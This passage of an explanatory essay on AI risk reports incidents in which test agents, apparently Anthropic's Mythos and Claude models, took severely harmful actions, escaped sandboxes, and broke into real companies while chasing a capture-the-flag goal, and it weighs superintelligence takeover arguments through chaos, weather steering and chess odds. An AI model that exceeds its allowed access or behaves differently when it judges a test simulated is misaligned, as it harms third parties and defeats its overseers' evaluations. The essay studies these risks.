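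The company also changed how it trains its models. When training Mythos 5, it had omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a further improvement in controlled tests in November.

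Such figures are hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.

### Wrong goals or erratic accidents

Much writing on AI risk is about a machine that steadily pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of capable models look like this or more like industrial accidents. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

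error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, the squared error is still 9, but the average is correct and all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

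The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question.

Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This held even among answers to the same question, so it was not only because hard questions take longer. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half of those answers, though accuracy was about the same. Larger models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose with model size, but that trend was noisy.

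In a separate experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't reduce bias. If bias and variance each made up half the error, averaging 32 answers would cut variance's share from 50% to about 3%. Hägele and colleagues point out that this seldom works for actions in the world. False tips to the police, for example, can't be averaged once they have been sent.

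They conclude that advanced systems working on hard tasks are more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a stable wrong goal. They also list limits to this conclusion. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe nothing in those tasks rewarded the wrong behaviour. Where training does reward the wrong behaviour, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. They did not test what causes the incoherence, and they could barely study open-ended goals, which have no agreed right answer. The models they tested are also much weaker than those in the 2026 incidents.

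Another weakness of the measure is that, as a ratio, it can rise even when the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 60 to 4 and variance falls from 40 to 6, the error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60%.

For yes-or-no outcomes the problem is worse. Score a harmful run as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and let p be the share of harmful runs. The right outcome is 0, so bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. The error-incoherence is then

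p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

If we treat Anthropic's simulated exercise as a single task, this measure gives 18% for Mythos 5 and 67% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model scores higher only because it did harm less often. A saboteur who waited for the right moment and struck in one run out of 100 would score 99%. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses this kind of squared error for its software tasks, so a high score on those tasks does not by itself rule out a consistent goal behind rare failures.

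The break-ins do not fit either picture well. The agents worked towards the flag for hundreds or thousands of actions, and all four runs of Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about the same company, so their behaviour was not erratic. But the flag was the goal their testers had given them, and they failed by disregarding limits that a sensible person would have assumed. Anthropic found a similar willingness to cross boundaries in its simulated tests, and suspects that the main cause is training tasks that rewarded cheating. If so, these cases are closer to the bias from faulty rewards that Hägele and colleagues worry about than to random scatter.

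### Why the incidents give neither a rate nor a severity cap

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic checked, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with the internet deliberately switched on, which it no longer does by default. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one in five, nearly 5,000 times the rate for the first three incidents.

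Neither number measures how often AI agents cause harm. Many of the 141,006 runs may never have reached the internet, and the search that produced the count is known to have missed a case elsewhere. The institute tested a single model, without its usual filters, on a break-in task. That test had only 43 runs, so even under identical conditions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

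Results also vary by task. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm in 27% of the capture-the-flag runs and tried to escape its test environment in 70% of the runs of another exercise. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 33% of the capture-the-flag runs but never tried to escape in the other exercise. Nobody knows how often ordinary work resembles either exercise, or how many incidents at other companies remain undetected or undisclosed.

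The worst of a few known cases is not a reliable cap on severity either. One upload to PyPI can run on any number of machines, depending on who installs it. The same mistake with a package that thousands of companies install automatically would have done far more damage, although taking over such a package is harder than registering an unused name. A real cap would have to be based on the systems, accounts and money that an agent can reach. Anthropic and Irregular could not have calculated one before these tests because they did not know that the agents could reach the internet.

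## Pinball and weather: how far chaos limits prediction and steering

The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 lacked facts that their testers could have given them in a sentence. Other facts are unavailable to anyone, such as whether it will rain in Paris six weeks from today. The weather is chaotic, so a forecast fails after a limited time even if the forecaster knows every law of motion. This limits what a superintelligence could predict, but not necessarily what it could do, because a chaotic system magnifies small pushes as well as small errors.

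### Why a pinball becomes unpredictable after about 12 bounces

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calculated the upper limit for a simplified game of pinball. Three discs of radius R stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with a gap of L between each pair. The ball loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed stays constant. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

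Suppose the player cannot tell two very slightly different launches apart. Their paths run parallel towards the same disc, a tiny distance db from each other. Let b be how far off-centre a path is and θ the angle at which it meets the disc's surface, so that b = R sin θ. A small difference in b then makes a difference in the angle of

dθ = db / (R cos θ).

A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so this difference counts twice, and the paths leave the disc at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

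new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error.

For discs with a radius of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by 5. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces. By then one path may strike the centre of a disc that the other misses.

More thinking does not help, because the geometry is already simple and the trouble lies in the starting point. Better measurement helps only a little. If the starting error is ε and the discs have size D, the number of predictable bounces is

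N = log(D/ε) / log 5.

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by log 1000 / log 5, or about four bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe such gains as logarithmic. Predicting 100 bounces would require knowing the position to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷² metres, but distances stop having a clear meaning in known physics at about 10⁻³⁵ metres.

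The figure of 12 bounces is approximate. The factor of 5 is a minimum because it leaves out the distance between the paths when they hit the disc and the angle between them from earlier bounces. With both included, the factor is nearly 7 for a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two discs, and the atom-sized error grows to the size of a disc in about 10 bounces.

Heninger also treats an atom's width as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows, but much finer precision is possible for something as heavy as a pinball. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be defined. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the best trade-off between the two gives an error of roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres at the first disc. If each bounce multiplies the error by 5, even this precision allows prediction for only about 22 bounces. In practice,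 vibrations and tiny bumps on the discs would spoil the prediction much sooner.

### Correcting the ball as it goes

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict the ball's path through the chaotic parts of the board. Heninger explains that professionals mostly avoid those parts. They catch the ball with the flippers, then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. He suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls because the game would otherwise be dull. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that a machine could beat people by the same method or by reacting faster.

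A player who could see the ball after every bounce and nudge it slightly would have another option. Such a player would not need to know where the ball will be in 100 bounces, only how far it has just strayed. Engineers use a simple equation for this kind of problem:

xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ + zₙ − uₙ.

Here x is the error at each step, a is the factor by which it grows, z is a random jolt and u is the correction. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) worked out the least information the controller needs to keep x from growing without limit.

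Suppose the controller knows that the error is no more than C in either direction. A sensor divides that range into M equal parts and reports which part contains the error. This makes the uncertainty M times smaller, the next step makes it a times larger, and a jolt adds at most B:

C_next = (a/M) C + B.

If M is greater than a, C settles at B / (1 − a/M). Otherwise it keeps growing. A growth factor of 5 requires at least six possible messages, and six keep the error within six times the largest jolt. If the jolts are no bigger than a micrometre, the ball stays within six micrometres of its path for as long as the corrections continue.

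A sensor that can send longer messages at some steps than at others needs, on average, only log₂ a bits per step, which for the pinball is about 2.3 bits per bounce. No method can manage with less. When several independent errors grow at once, by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate as

R ≥ Σ log₂ |λᵢ| bits per step,

counting only factors greater than 1. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends this comparison to controllers that receive their information over a noisy channel.

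Predicting 100 bounces takes the same amount of information as correcting the ball through 100 bounces, about 232 bits. A predictor needs all of it before the first bounce, which means measuring the ball's starting state to about 70 decimal places. A controller can collect 2.3 bits per bounce, because it can wait for each error to grow large enough to measure.

The theorem sets the minimum information a controller needs, but does not guarantee that the controller can push hard enough or soon enough. A nudge that comes four bounces late has to be 625 times as large. An unusually big jolt can also throw the ball outside the sensor's range. When that happens, a controller designed by Kostina and colleagues searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error again. This works in their equations, but a real ball may have left the table by then. Steering also fails soon after corrections stop.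 A ball held to within six micrometres would be two centimetres off after five bounces.

### Does the argument prove too much?

People can plan without predicting every chaotic system that affects them. They have travelled to the Moon and live through Antarctic winters without being able to forecast a month of weather. They build shelters that work in almost any weather, so they don't need a forecast. Chaos therefore doesn't by itself show that a superintelligence could not plan much better than we can. The argument that it does assumes that planning requires prediction and that chaos is common and defeats prediction, but those premises would imply that people cannot plan either.

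Heninger and Johnson argue more narrowly that some tasks have a low ceiling, while many others leave ample room above human ability. AI Impacts illustrates the range with tic-tac-toe (which most people already play perfectly), chess (at which computers have beaten the best humans since 1997), and pinball. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman claim that people helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this because people are bad at many things that do not look inherently unpredictable.

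Chaos would make a superintelligence harmless only if every dangerous plan depended on a chaotic process that the system could neither avoid nor correct. Nobody has shown that this is true, but nobody has measured how much predictable structure people have overlooked either, so we can't conclude that a superintelligence would find a great deal of it.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives some evidence that people are well short of the limit on prediction. Sotala accepts that uncertainty about the world accumulates and that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. But in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events, the best performers, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away.

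If exponential error growth had limited the ordinary forecasters, predicting three times as far ahead should have required far better information. Yet some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, and Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors. Their advantage seems to have come mostly from better reasoning, which leaves room for machines to improve on human forecasts. People's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables, and an AI could follow many lines of research at once. The tournament shows that ordinary forecasters had not reached the limit of prediction, but not how far that limit lies beyond the superforecasters.

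Sotala also cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Shanteau lists weather forecasters among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those who do not. Forecasters face a chaotic system, but they make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether it was right.

The human brain is harder to predict. AI Impacts argues that chaos in networks of neurons would make even a nearly perfect copy of a brain diverge from the original within about a second. If so, a superintelligence could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of sentences on a simulation and picking the one that works. This is a good reason to doubt that method, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could manipulate people in other ways. A swindler can succeed without simulating the victim, by watching how the victim reacts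 and adjusting the story.

### A month of weather, with hindsight

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The estimate goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think better instruments could not extend the limit indefinitely.

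In pinball, each thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by another four bounces, so unlimited precision would allow an unlimited forecast. Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere smaller errors grow faster, since a gust changes within seconds and a storm system over days. Suppose, for illustration, that removing errors the size of a storm system adds four days to a forecast, removing errors half that size adds two more, the next halving adds one, and so on. These gains total no more than eight days, however good the instruments. Strictly, the butterfly effect is this faster growth of smaller errors, though people often use the phrase for any kind of chaos.

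Vonich and Hakim (2026) dispute the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. It predicts the weather six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by using its output as the next starting point. For 732 start times, two on every day of 2020, they ran a forecast and compared it with the actual weather. They then worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would reduce the error, and repeated the process hundreds of times.

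The changes cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the start times, the researchers extended the search to 32 days. Those forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill for 27.5 days and kept some statistically significant skill until day 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because Vonich and Hakim found each starting state by fitting it to the weather that followed. They say they have no way to find such states in real time.

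With discs this far apart, for any order of bounces there is a starting position that produces it, as long as the ball never hits the same disc twice in a row. So after watching a ball bounce 20 times, someone could calculate a starting position, to about 14 decimal places, that reproduces all 20 bounces, even in a slightly wrong model of the table. That calculation would not help them predict the path of the next ball.

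The weather search shows signs of the same sensitivity. Beyond 14 days, the adjustments were so fine that the researchers had to switch from numbers with about 7 significant digits to ones with about 16. When they gave GraphCast two almost identical starting states, the difference between the forecasts shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. At that rate, an error grows roughly a billionfold in 30 days.

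On average, the changes strengthened the circulation of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon data also suggest that the original starting states understate part of this circulation. A forecaster could apply this average correction in advance more easily than the rest of the changes, but it reduced the error by only 1 to 2% when the researchers used it alone.

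They also tried the adjusted starting states in Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design. Its error fell most for forecasts four days ahead, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same range. Some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably came from adjustments that cancelled GraphCast's own errors, much as the evolved creatures benefited from errors in their simulators.

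Vonich and Hakim conclude that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least 30 days, and that tiny errors may affect it only weakly. Their conclusions depend on whether tiny errors have as little effect in the atmosphere as they do in GraphCast.

### Do learned weather models contain the butterfly effect?

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested for this growth in four newer AI models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. They ran 50 forecasts per model from a single date in June 2021 and measured how much the winds diverged over five days. In all four models the differences spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid initial growth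 at small scales poorly.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models began with differences that were already as large as they could get, so they could not grow. Only one, NeuralGCM, started with much smaller differences at that scale, and they did not grow as expected.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found a likely cause in the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They compared the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the 24-hour version, tiny errors grew slowly, and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, errors grew much faster, resembling the butterfly effect, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

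The 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so some of the lost skill may come from its own errors building up over more steps. But the team found a similar pattern in a small artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the explosive error growth, and predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals.

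The same paper also describes networks trained to run the weather backwards, one of which reconstructed the past with useful accuracy for 6.5 days. A physics-based model fails at this almost at once, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and running them in reverse amplifies every small error. The network has apparently learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

GraphCast moves in six-hour steps, and the version Vonich and Hakim used has a grid spacing of about 100 kilometres, so it probably has the same gap. That would make it easier to find a starting state from which GraphCast tracks the real weather for a month, whether or not the real atmosphere would follow the same path from that state. Their result has not overturned the two-week limit, but the limit's exact length is uncertain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that what scientists know about how tiny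 errors grow comes largely from numerical models that are also flawed.

These networks nevertheless match or beat the best physics-based forecasts up to about ten days ahead, and run thousands of times faster. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the networks do well because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without following each small motion and its errors. If that is right, much of the recent progress in forecasting came from finding predictable structure that people had not fully used. Sotala expected this kind of room for improvement.

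### Steering a simulated cyclone

People have tried to steer storms since at least 1961, when an American aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther in the hope of disturbing its clouds. Project Stormfury continued such experiments for about two decades without showing that they worked.

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried a method closer to that of the pinball player who corrects after every bounce. They simulated 101 versions of a cyclone with slightly different humidity at the start, and picked one at random to stand for the real storm. The controller received slightly inaccurate measurements of this storm every hour and used the other 100 simulations to estimate the storm's state and forecast it one hour ahead.

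The controller used those forecasts to calculate where drying the air just above the sea would most raise the pressure at the storm's centre, which weakens a cyclone. The program then removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air in those places, and repeated the process every hour for 72 hours. The goal was a modest rise in central pressure, from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

The controller was run at six settings, which ranged from drying the air almost everywhere near the storm to drying only the few places where the benefit looked clearest. Five of the six settings weakened the storm and substantially reduced its strongest winds. The more selective settings took longer to show an effect but reached similar results. The controller was given no description of how cyclones work, but it found the best places to dry the air, about 250 kilometres from the centre. Drying the air there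 reduced the moisture feeding the ring of tall clouds around the eye.

In the simulation, drying less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time could be enough, because the place and time were chosen afresh every hour. An earlier study of weakening cyclones by cooling the ocean had concluded that it would take about 100,000 square kilometres, and judged the idea futile.

The pushes were still enormous by human standards. The controller removed about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in roughly the lowest 500 metres, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. Thin chemical films on water can reduce evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work under a cyclone or what else they would do to the sea. Someone would also have to keep moving the operation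 in the middle of the storm.

The most selective setting failed to weaken the cyclone. Sawada and colleagues did not measure how often each setting succeeds, so this one may have failed by chance, but the result suggests that the pushes cannot shrink indefinitely and still weaken the cyclone.

The "real" storm and the controller's forecasts also came from the same computer model. The controller had to work from imperfect measurements, a problem many earlier studies ignored, but it never faced a storm that followed different rules from its forecasts, as a real cyclone would. The simulated instruments gave generous coverage, with readings at every second grid point in each direction, 10 kilometres apart. Sawada and colleagues present the work as a way to search for possible interventions and do not claim that anyone could carry this one out.

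### What chaos denies a superintelligence and what it offers

Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact consequences with no chance to correct them. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off events no human could follow, which end with somebody building factories able to kill everyone. No amount of intelligence would make such a plan reliable, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on details too small to measure.

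A superintelligence would presumably know this and choose plans that work under many conditions, or keep checking and correcting as it went. The need to correct gives people some protection, because the system has to keep its sensors and its means of acting for as long as the plan lasts, and others may notice them or cut them off. People can also steer the other way, which may stop a small push from growing into a large change.

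Small pushes can have large effects on the weather because the atmosphere amplifies them. Steering it may require little information. If the atmosphere had 1,000 independent errors that each doubled once a day, the data-rate theorem would require only 1,000 bits a day to keep them all from growing, less than a short email. The hard part would be measuring the right 1,000 things and having machines in place to push on them. A superintelligence might design better machines than we can, but someone or something would still have to build them and get them to the storm in time.

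A push can also go wrong when the actor's model is wrong. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used an AI weather model to search for small changes in wind and temperature that would reduce extreme rain in 219 events from 2022. An existing method that optimised the changes directly removed about 95% of the forecast rain from the target areas. In some cases the rain vanished without affecting neighbouring areas, which does not happen in real weather.

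Their own method kept the changes closer to realistic weather and removed between 31 and 85% of the rain, depending on its strength. In the examples they show, some of that rain fell on neighbouring regions instead. When they tried the changes in GraphCast, the rain decreased clearly in the Indian and Brazilian cases but only partly in a Japanese typhoon. They did not test the changes in a physics-based model. An actor who relied on the first method might get a flood on a day they expected to be dry. Using the second method to protect one town might flood a neighbouring one.

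How much harm a push does depends greatly on how far ahead its effects lie. Someone who stirs the air at random may change which storms occur a month later, as may anyone who opens a window. Such disturbances do not make storms more frequent on average or raise their maximum severity, which depends on how much heat a warm sea can supply. But some chaotic systems can settle into more than one lasting pattern, and a push at the wrong moment could move them from a harmless pattern to a harmful one.

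Within the range of a forecast, an actor with enough control could steer a cyclone away from one coast and towards another. But it would have trouble learning from the result, because nobody can rerun the same storm without the intervention. Controllers in a simulation can make that comparison repeatedly, but the crews of Project Stormfury could only compare the storms they had seeded with others that were never quite the same.

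## Chess with missing pieces: how much material superior skill can replace

In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules stay fixed, and a piece goes exactly where its owner puts it, so there are none of the measurement problems that make weather hard to steer. If the stronger player starts with pieces missing, the game tests, on a small scale, how far skill can make up for a lack of resources.

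### Ratings and handicaps

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. If the opponent's rating is D points higher than a player's own, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Equal players therefore expect 0.5 points each per game, and a player rated 400 points lower expects about 0.09. A casual player might be rated 1100, a master 2200, and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, about 2850. The program Stockfish 14 is rated at an estimated 3549. Under the formula, the casual player would average one point in about 1.3 million games against Stockfish.

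When chess players are unevenly matched, the stronger one can make the game worth playing by giving "odds", which means starting without some pieces. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A full army is worth 39 points, not counting the king, so a player who gives queen odds starts with 30.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal, who is rated about 1100, describes playing Stockfish at full strength. With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by leaving nothing undefended and trading pieces at every chance. Trading off all the knights and bishops turns a material lead of 39 points to 30 into 27 to 18, which raises the advantage from 30% to 50%. It also leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps.

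When Stockfish played without two bishops, titotal won about half the time, though the post describes only four games. When Stockfish played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get the first win, a success rate of about 2%.

Without a rook, Stockfish could play the opening almost as if nothing were missing, because a rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game. The usual count makes two bishops worth only one point more than a rook. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has worked on chess programs for many years, now puts a rook at about 4 points in the starting position and a bishop at 3.5, which makes two bishops worth nearly twice as much as a rook.

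It also takes some skill to use a material advantage. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the rank below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 to an eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position against a superintelligence to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. The amateur can win with an extra queen, titotal replied, and people might have a comparable advantage over a hostile AI that they discovered early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. A weaker AI under human control might then help defeat a stronger one. titotal did not claim to know how large an advantage people would need.

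### A program that expects mistakes

Stockfish is a superb chess player, but it was not designed to play without a queen, as it did in titotal's test. With a queen missing, every move loses against perfect replies. Stockfish chooses moves by assuming that its opponent will reply as well as possible, so it has little basis for favoring a move that sets a trap.

Since then, volunteers have adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, for handicap games. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the program's ordinary networks played badly with several pieces missing, and sometimes moved as if absent bishops were still on the board, so the volunteers trained new ones. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and a fellow developer explain that a new network plays 100,000 to 500,000 games with pieces missing against networks that imitate people, and learns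 which moves people are likely to overlook.

Leela's search also needed changing. It examines continuations one position at a time and spends more effort on moves that have turned out well for whichever side is to play. The longer it searches, the stronger the replies it predicts from its opponent, so in a handicap game a long search finds the answer to every trap and stops recommending them.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this with queen odds against a fixed opponent. Leela won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% with 800, but only 25% with 20,000. Joshi's remedy was to stop improving the imagined opponent. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes its estimate of what the opponent will do:

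P(reply) = visits to that reply before the freeze / all visits before the freeze.

Suppose the opponent has one good reply and one blunder, and seven of the search's first ten visits go to the good reply. An ordinary search would soon stop considering the blunder and give the trap no value. Joshi's version still assumes a 30% chance of the blunder, however long it searches its own moves. With this change, the share of games won rose from 37% to 58% to 82% as the search got longer. Against people online, the handicap programs gained about 150 rating points.

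Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares Leela's approach to rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks at random breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time beats that opponent but would lose to anyone who switched to scissors. Leela similarly avoids trades that a sound player would accept and steers into unfamiliar positions. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish this, but people often fail to. Kaufman adds that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, because 8 points of material against 9 is a better ratio than 4 against 5.

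### Results against strong players

In March 2025, Kaufman estimated the rating a person needed to break even with these programs in games of five minutes plus three seconds a move. On the scale for fast games at Lichess, a chess website, it was about 2550 with an extra queen, 3050 with an extra rook and 3200 with an extra knight. Carlsen's rating on that scale was 3131. Kaufman recalled that a decade earlier, ordinary grandmasters with an extra knight were about even with the best program in fast games, and people would have taken the idea of giving them an extra queen as a joke.

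titotal's rating on the same scale was 1200. The Elo formula would give a player with that rating about one point in 2,400 games against an opponent rated 2550. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and slower games would help the human a lot. Even so, the same extra queen that beat Stockfish nine times out of ten would probably lose nearly every fast game against Leela. Leela is not clearly better at ordinary chess, since Stockfish won a match between the two in 2025, as McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, mentions. The difference is that the handicap version carries knowledge about its opponents.

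McShane also reports the best-known result, in which Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 even though he had an extra knight. According to Kaufman's account, quoted in Guier (2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Nakamura won the first of 16 games, drew two and lost 13. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% against the same version in 80 games, with no wins. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura later lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook and drew an even faster match with an extra queen.

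Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, sorted games against one version of the program by handicap, rating and speed. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing continue. Leela also moves almost instantly, and people tend to copy its pace and play worse. Gillen guessed that such effects inflated the program's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. That error is large, but much smaller than the gap between titotal's rating and the rating needed to break even.

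Gillen also expected moderate room for improvement. Leela's training used a model of people in general, but a program could study one opponent's past games to find that person's likely mistakes.

### What thinking time is worth

Leela's results at knight odds get worse as its human opponents get more time.

| Opponent | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
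| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports the Lenderman result. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report on Benjamin, and Kaufman posted Caruana's result in the same discussion. These matches involved different people and versions of Leela, so they do not isolate the effect of time. But Caruana, who was ranked second in the world, lost heavily about a day after Benjamin, a much lower-ranked grandmaster, won. Leela took only about a second per move in both matches.

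A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 tested slow play more strictly, with prize money and precautions against cheating. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of 31 games at rook odds. The humans had an average rating of 2166, and Leela performed at a rating of 2321. In fast games at the same handicap against players from the world's top 50, it had performed at 2909. The extra time therefore lowered Leela's performance rating by about 600 points, although many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

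The humans needed the time because winning took more than one good plan. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing each of a player's moves with Stockfish's choice, and everyone who beat Leela in Jerusalem scored at least 97%. Some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela usually wore down the human's advantage until one serious error made the game close.

As a rough model, suppose a person playing Leela has to make 40 difficult moves, with an independent 5% chance of a serious error on each. The chance of at least one error is 87%. If extra time halves the error rate, this falls only to 64%. But if the handicap is so large that Leela needs three errors to win, the same halving cuts its chance from 32% to 8%. Extra material and extra time therefore reinforce each other, because a big lead gives a careful player room for a few mistakes.

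One extra second per move can help a human beat an engine that starts with less material. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela had no queen and the human had no queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which gave the human three minutes with no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so this gave the winner around 40% more time. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The next challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight, opened in March and returned to three minutes with no added time.

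Xiong had a losing record on his first day. Another player, with a Lichess rating of about 2470, told Gillen that it took about 70 games to get above 50% with an extra queen. People can learn the program's tricks, as the comparison with rock-paper-scissors suggests, if they can keep playing after they lose.

### Positions that skill cannot save

The effect of a handicap depends on which pieces are missing as well as their point value, because limiting a skilled opponent's options can matter more than reducing the total value of its pieces. Leela is 12 points down without its knights and bishops, the same as without its queen and a knight. A reader of Gillen's post who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela at the first handicap within about ten games, but expected to lose at the second. With only a queen and two rooks behind its pawns, Leela had few ways to set a trap, and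 after some trades the reader could check each of its possible moves for danger.

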